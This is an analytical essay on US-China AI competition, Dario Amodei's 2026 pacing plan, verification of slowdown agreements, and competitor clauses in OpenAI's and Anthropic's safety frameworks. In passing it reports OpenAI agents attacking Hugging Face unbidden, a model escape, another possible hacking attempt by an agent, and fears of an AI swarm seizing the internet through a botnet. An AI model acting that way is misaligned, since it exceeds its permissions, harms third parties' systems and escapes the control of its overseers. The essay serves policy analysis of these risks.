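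Much of Chinese policy aims to spread the use of AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China is short of advanced chips, which gives it good reason to concentrate on spreading the models it already has.

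Other evidence suggests that some Chinese companies, and possibly the government, are pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that AGI is the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same of his company in February 2025, when it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for attention to 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which translators render either as "artificial general intelligence" or as the much less alarming "general-purpose AI".

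These accounts are compatible, since a government can promote adoption while its leading companies pursue AGI. If the government cares mainly about adoption, an American pause is unlikely to set off a national sprint for a decisive weapon. But the companies would still build their next models on schedule, so the evidence on deployment is weak evidence that they would slow down. It is more relevant to how harmful a few lost months would be.

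China's aims may also change. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing "like a closing window". If American officials keep describing AGI as what decides national power, Chinese officials may come to agree.

### Amodei's three steps

In January 2026 Dario Amodei still thought that slowing down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel 2026, introduction to a French translation of Amodei's later essay). By September he had changed his mind.

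In a July 28 open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They were asking for the means to slow down together, not for their own employers to slow down alone. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the letter and the resignation of the researcher Jacob Coxon as part of the background to Amodei's essay.

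In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his view. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

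He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as METR, access like that of an employee. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines training as well as finished models.
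2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. That step takes little development time by itself, and Puel calls the company's unilateral measures modest. Any measure that would slow the whole industry depended on others agreeing. Anthropic went further in November, when it postponed a training run and set a 14-day limit.

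The plan treats China as a future partner, but also as the reason to slow down by no more than the American lead. To extend that lead, Amodei asked Washington to stop sales to China of powerful chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his hope that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

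In the race model's terms, he wants a larger lead, Δ, and intends to use it for safety. The leader's safety in the model is Δ/e, where e is enmity, so this works if enmity stays the same. But if controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and the resentment they caused doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4. Whether controls raise enmity that much is unknown, but the proposal is weaker if they do.

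In his second essay, Amodei restated the three steps and named five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He described halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", and wanted both cooperation with China on safety and firm export controls. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord had recommended similar steps to the industry.

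### Beijing's answer

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) attributes the reply to the foreign ministry, so either both ministries replied or one of the reports names the wrong ministry. Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy.

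Global Times interviewed researchers who focused on the two roles the essay gives China. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions meant to slow China down. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. A similar analysis published by Fudan University looked for the commercial interests behind Anthropic's earlier policy papers.

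Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If he is right, neither the American nor the Chinese government can easily let its companies slow down, even if their chief executives want to.

The commercial charge is fair, but Amodei could have an interest in chip controls and still be right about the danger. Xiang's objection is more serious because it concerns the terms on offer. Amodei wants China to cooperate on pacing after the United States has spent several years trying to increase its lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States should be ready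 to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. On this view chip controls are a bargaining tool, and Washington would have to be willing to give some of them up.

The published Chinese responses mostly attack the controls and Amodei's motives. We can't infer from them whether Chinese developers would match a slowdown that came without controls, since nobody has offered one.

### Washington's answer

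Trump and his allies treated the calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (September 15, 2026), Garekar judged that major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

But the administration had been talking to China about AI for months. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two delegations discussed guardrails and a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Two months later, by contrast, Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for the next round of talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times.

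If either side's explanation is right, the weaker side is more willing to negotiate limits. Both explanations make the people giving them look good, so they are poor evidence of what either government wants. But they show why it is hard to offer restraint, since the other side may take the offer as a sign of weakness.

By October, Bessent was criticizing AI "alarmism", but he accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026)).

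### The incident channel

Xi's visit to Washington in late September produced the first concrete result. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI, and a channel the two governments could use to tell each other about AI incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both in almost the same words but used the term AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

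*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It also reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A threshold matters because companies have an incentive to call an embarrassing escape minor. Each government also has a reason to stay silent, because an alert would reveal something about the escaped model's capability to its rival.

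After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of these agreements requires anyone to slow down, so neither side gives up any of its lead, which may be why they were possible. They could still matter to the competition argument if the channel prevents one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. They are also weak evidence against the claim that talking to China about AI is pointless, since neither government has yet had to make a sacrifice.

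### What verification would need

A pact to slow down would require more trust than a hotline. In the race model, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and the two teams agree to keep their safety at 0.9. With an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing if it keeps the agreement, but it can win and get almost 0.5 by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.5. With an enmity of 0.4, it gets 0.54 by keeping the agreement, so it has no reason to cheat. An agreement therefore depends more on inspection when the two sides are more hostile.

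Inspectors could check a promise about released models by testing them. To check a pause, they would have to confirm that no large training run was under way. To check a limit like Anthropic's, they would need to see how a company's researchers use an unreleased model.

Testing released models is the easy part, and Americans currently have the advantage. CAISI can download the weights of Chinese models and run any test on them, which Chinese researchers can't do with closed American models.

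Large training runs are harder to check. They need big data centers, which use a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would compare these snapshots with the developer's records of its training runs. Governments would also have to track who owns the chips, to stop anyone assembling a large untracked stock. Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centers would defeat this system unless other countries took part.

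In Amodei's plan, only embedded evaluators could see what happens to an unreleased model. He compares them with the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. This could work within one country, but an American team inside DeepSeek, or a Chinese team inside OpenAI, would see the techniques each side fears losing.

Arms control offers a partial model for verifying restraint. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what left the factory without having free access to the inside. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to meter a data center's chips and power while keeping inspectors away from the code. The comparison fails for finished models, because a file of weights can leave without passing through a gate.

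Verification could be imperfect, but it would have to catch cheating quickly compared with the lead. Suppose both sides stop, one secretly resumes, and the other takes two months to notice. The cheater gains up to two months. An American lead of seven months could shrink to five if China cheated, or grow to nine if an American company did. The United States could therefore tolerate slower detection than China could, at least while its lead is that long. If AI doubles the pace of research, each undetected month will yield twice as much progress.

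The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies isn't enough for risks on the scale Amodei describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability, drawing on experience with arms control between rivals. It would also give a body with wider legitimacy the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. Giving a body that authority seems unlikely while Trump is reluctant to add any guardrails. A much smaller first step would be shared rules for what counts as an incident, which the two governments need anyway for their new channel.

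## Whether American developers act on the argument they make

In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent the White House advice on its AI Action Plan, citing the contest over AI leadership to support quite different requests.

OpenAI warned that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing", citing DeepSeek. It asked the federal government to shield companies from state AI laws if they cooperated with it voluntarily. It also wanted to keep training on copyrighted material, and said the race would be "effectively over" if only Chinese developers could do so. Google wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and "balanced" export controls that would not burden American cloud companies. Meta argued that the United States would beat China with open models, and it opposed export limits on them. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, more electricity, and government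 testing of models for national security risks.

The table lists these positions beside each company's safety framework. A competitor clause lets a developer loosen its commitments if rivals do not match them. The Google DeepMind and Meta entries describe the companies' 2025 frameworks, whose details may have changed since.

| Developer | Claim about China | Policy asked for | Framework | Competitor clause |
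|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The American lead is narrow and shrinking (2025) | Protection from state laws; use of copyrighted training data | Preparedness Framework, April 2025, under revision | It may lower safeguards if a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones |
| Anthropic | The United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months (2026) | Tighter chip controls, action on distillation, exports of American AI; mandatory testing | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | It promises to delay only if it is far ahead or if all its closest rivals are careful |
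| Google DeepMind | Democracies should lead in AI, with no country named (2025) | Federal law to override state rules; "balanced" export controls | Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols |
| Meta | Open American models are the way to beat China (2025) | No export limits on open models; use of copyrighted training data | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | None as such, but it stops development only over a danger its model would "uniquely" enable |

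Meta's position is the hardest to reconcile with its own claim, because anyone in China can download its open models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a chatbot on Meta's Llama. Meta replied that one outdated model was irrelevant compared with China's investment in AI.

### From the 2028 paper to binding rules

Anthropic made its fullest case about China in *2028*, a paper published on May 14, 2026. The company estimated the American lead at "at least several months" and argued that it could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028. It said this would require Washington to close the gaps in chip controls, deter distillation and promote American AI abroad. None of these measures would restrict American developers.

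Anthropic also made an argument in the paper that critics of the race often make. If Chinese companies are close behind, it wrote, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic's remedy was a longer lead, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. But it did not say how many of the 12 to 24 months American companies should spend on caution. Amodei addressed that question in his pacing plan four months later.

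*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June, proposes rules that would bind his own company, Anthropic, and compares them to the rules for aircraft. Outside testers would have to check the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay and promised the proposal substantial financial backing. Anthropic would not have done this if it only wanted to use competition with China to avoid regulation.

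In August 2026, 17 months after seeking protection from state laws, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of frontier models during training and testing, and better cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had just made such monitoring mandatory for its own most capable models, so complying with the rule would probably have cost it less than a rival that had not.

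Political spending has followed the older positions more closely. Leading the Future, a political group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, opposes state AI laws. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The group said laws like his would help China win. Meta has funded its own groups to support state candidates who favor the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safeguards and chip controls.

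Brockman gave the money personally, and OpenAI is not a donor. Still, in November 2026 he signed a proposal for limits on AI while backing a group that had invoked China to attack the RAISE Act, a disclosure law. He could defend both by saying that he wants one national rule instead of fifty state ones. But the group went beyond objecting to state rules and claimed that the law's content would help China.

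### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI published its current framework on April 15, 2025, a month after its submission. It uses two capability thresholds. A model at High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at Critical could open new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case in which another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

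- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The reasoning concerns marginal risk, the danger one model adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival's unguarded model gives an attacker a 5% chance of success, and OpenAI's model without its filters would give the same 5%. The filters prevent little, since the attacker can use the rival's model. If OpenAI's model would raise the chance to 15%, removing the filters adds ten percentage points of risk, and the clause should not apply.

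A careless rival gives OpenAI a good reason to loosen safeguards on its newest model only if the rival is about as capable as OpenAI. Chinese models that trail by several months are a poor reason, and a careless American company at OpenAI's level would be a better one.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak when the rival publishes its model's weights. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, so almost any working filter would meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk is a stricter limit, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

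Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, partly by weighing the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI doesn't have to disclose how much that risk influenced the decision.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Fortune (2025) quoted the one-sentence summary from OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), in which the company said it "may adjust" its requirements. The announcement then listed the conditions, so the quoted sentence sounds looser on its own than the policy is.

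### Anthropic's promises about rivals

The core of Anthropic's old policy had no such exception. Anthropic described the May 2025 version as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite separated what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally".

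It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Semafor relayed a shorter version from an Anthropic executive, who had told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in particular competitive situations. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

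| Situation | Evidence needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is far ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it still has a significant lead |
| All close competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
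| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay would apply in a close race where at least one serious competitor is careless, because Anthropic would not be far ahead and not every competitor would be careful. Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy.

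It may also be the present situation, since Anthropic reported in November that, based on the progress it expected, it had met the threshold for automated research. OpenAI and Google each have a model within three points of Anthropic's best on the Artificial Analysis index, so Anthropic could hardly claim to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The other promise would not apply if even one developer near the same level, possibly xAI or a Chinese company, had weak safeguards.

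A larger lead over China would not change this. If the United States gained the 12-to-24-month lead hoped for in the 2028 paper, OpenAI and Google could still be only a few weeks behind Anthropic. Anthropic would then have no obligation to use any of the national lead for caution, because the appendix measures Anthropic's lead over every competitor, including American ones.

Anthropic can still pause alone. In April 2026, after readers questioned the new wording, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The current policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This is much weaker than the old commitment because outsiders can't tell when strong consideration should have led to a pause.

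Zvi Mowshowitz sees the rewrite as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Mowshowitz points out that Karnofsky wasn't at the company when it made those commitments. That matters less to whether Karnofsky is right than to whether outsiders should rely on Anthropic's future promises.

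### Whether anyone has used a clause

Neither company has publicly invoked its clause. OpenAI's conditions require an announcement, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it has not formally lowered its safeguards this way. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation of a careful developer pausing while others went ahead without strong protections had "not yet arisen". If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish an analysis of its competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

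Neither clause names China, a Chinese company or any other rival. OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI developer", and Anthropic to "competitors".

Zhipu may have given OpenAI an opportunity to act on the competition argument when it published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28. It isn't public whether the model's hacking ability reached OpenAI's High threshold. Four days after the release, OpenAI rated Astra its first Critical model and announced stronger safeguards for it.

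Astra did expose a different weakness. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it was still using that version when Astra reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that much of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fit the systems the company was building. No replacement had appeared by early December.

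Companies can also loosen a safety framework by rewriting it, and this has mattered more than the clauses. OpenAI has to confirm what a rival did and show that its own safeguards remain stronger before it can use its clause. Anthropic did not have to prove anything about a particular rival when it dropped its promise to pause. SB 53 now requires a company in Anthropic's position to publish the new text and its reasons for the change, but the law allows competition as a reason.

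### Sacks's challenge

David Sacks argues that companies that think their models are dangerous can slow down on their own. He has a point, since no law stops them and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done it. How companies respond to this challenge also shows which will accept a disadvantage themselves and which only want rules for others.

However, it fits badly with his complaint after Kimi K3 that regulation is how America loses the race, since a voluntary delay helps Chinese rivals as much as an imposed one. If another American company is just as advanced, the national lead may survive, but the company that paused loses business to it, and the companies say this loss is what deters them from pausing.

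Part of Amodei's reply is that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The best evidence he could cite is the limited release of Mythos Preview, the six-week delay and the 14-day wait, all from 2026. Each was a visible commercial sacrifice. His claim is harder to check for earlier years, when the company announced few delays.

Anthropic announced no development delay while its policy still contained a firm promise to pause, and it announced its first long delay nine months after removing that promise. A defender could say that the new policy was more honest about what the company would do and did not make the company less careful. A critic could answer that the new policy made the six-week delay voluntary, so the company can withdraw it.

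Amodei also argues against stopping altogether, because he thinks that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He doesn't say in the essay what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion.

OpenAI offers a similar assurance in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, in which Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose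 human control to it. Landymore (2026) mocked him in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* for worrying about the pace of an industry he helps lead.

Landymore's joke is a little unfair, because Altman had paused training after the September escape. But a limit that takes effect only when every company agrees requires nothing of OpenAI until then, whereas Amodei's 14-day wait started without an agreement.

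Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture". In its policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, and its proposal applies only above a compute threshold. Those features reduce the risk of capture but do not remove it, because a company that already has embedded evaluators and testing staff would adapt to the rules more cheaply than a competitor of the same size without them.

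### Racing China or racing each other

Safety critics suspect that American companies use China as an excuse and are really racing one another. The clauses give this suspicion some support, because they apply to any competitor, and the closest competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI are American.

The length of Anthropic's wait also supports it. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and adopted 14. If a new model doubles the pace of research, a 60-day wait sets research back about 30 days, so a developer with a seven-month lead over a Chinese rival that copied nothing would still be ahead after six such waits. Competition with China alone therefore doesn't explain the 14-day wait. Fear of OpenAI or Google explains it better, because a month's delay could let either overtake Anthropic.

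The companies reasonably answer that they need the government to restrain all American developers at once. A company bound by the same rule as its American rivals loses little ground to them. It could still lose ground to China, and Anthropic proposes to limit that loss with chip controls. The position is consistent, but it depends on whether the controls work and whether Anthropic is willing to accept the same rules when it is behind.

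OpenAI's record is less consistent over time. In 2025 it cited China's progress when it asked Washington to block state laws, and in 2026 it asked a state to strengthen one. Accidents at OpenAI and Astra's hacking ability came in between, so OpenAI may have changed its mind for good reasons. Google and Meta asked for relief from rules or export limits and, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, have announced no comparable pause. Neither had a publicly known accident like OpenAI's, so the lack of a pause is little evidence of how they would behave after one.

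Anthropic has also acted inconsistently with its own account of China. If the Chinese government is the threat Anthropic describes, protecting model weights should come before almost everything else, yet in 2026 the company stopped promising to reach SL4 unilaterally. It later used part of its six-week delay to improve security, which is more consistent with that account.

### The White House Accord

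On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Two weeks earlier, Trump had said the only guardrail AI needed was a good president. Amodei writes that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators.

Anthropic had committed to evaluators before the accord, and OpenAI began working with its own in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The groups work on site in a secure environment, and the arrangements cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI chose Transluce even though it had publicly reported signs of another possible hacking attempt by an OpenAI agent in September.

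Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 to put the accord into practice. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The December deadline matters most for SpaceX, which owns xAI, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

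The commitments are voluntary, and an audit delays a model only if somebody acts on its findings. But the commitments apply only to American companies, and China promised nothing in return. The administration, which warns against handing China the lead, has therefore accepted at least a mild form of unilateral restraint.
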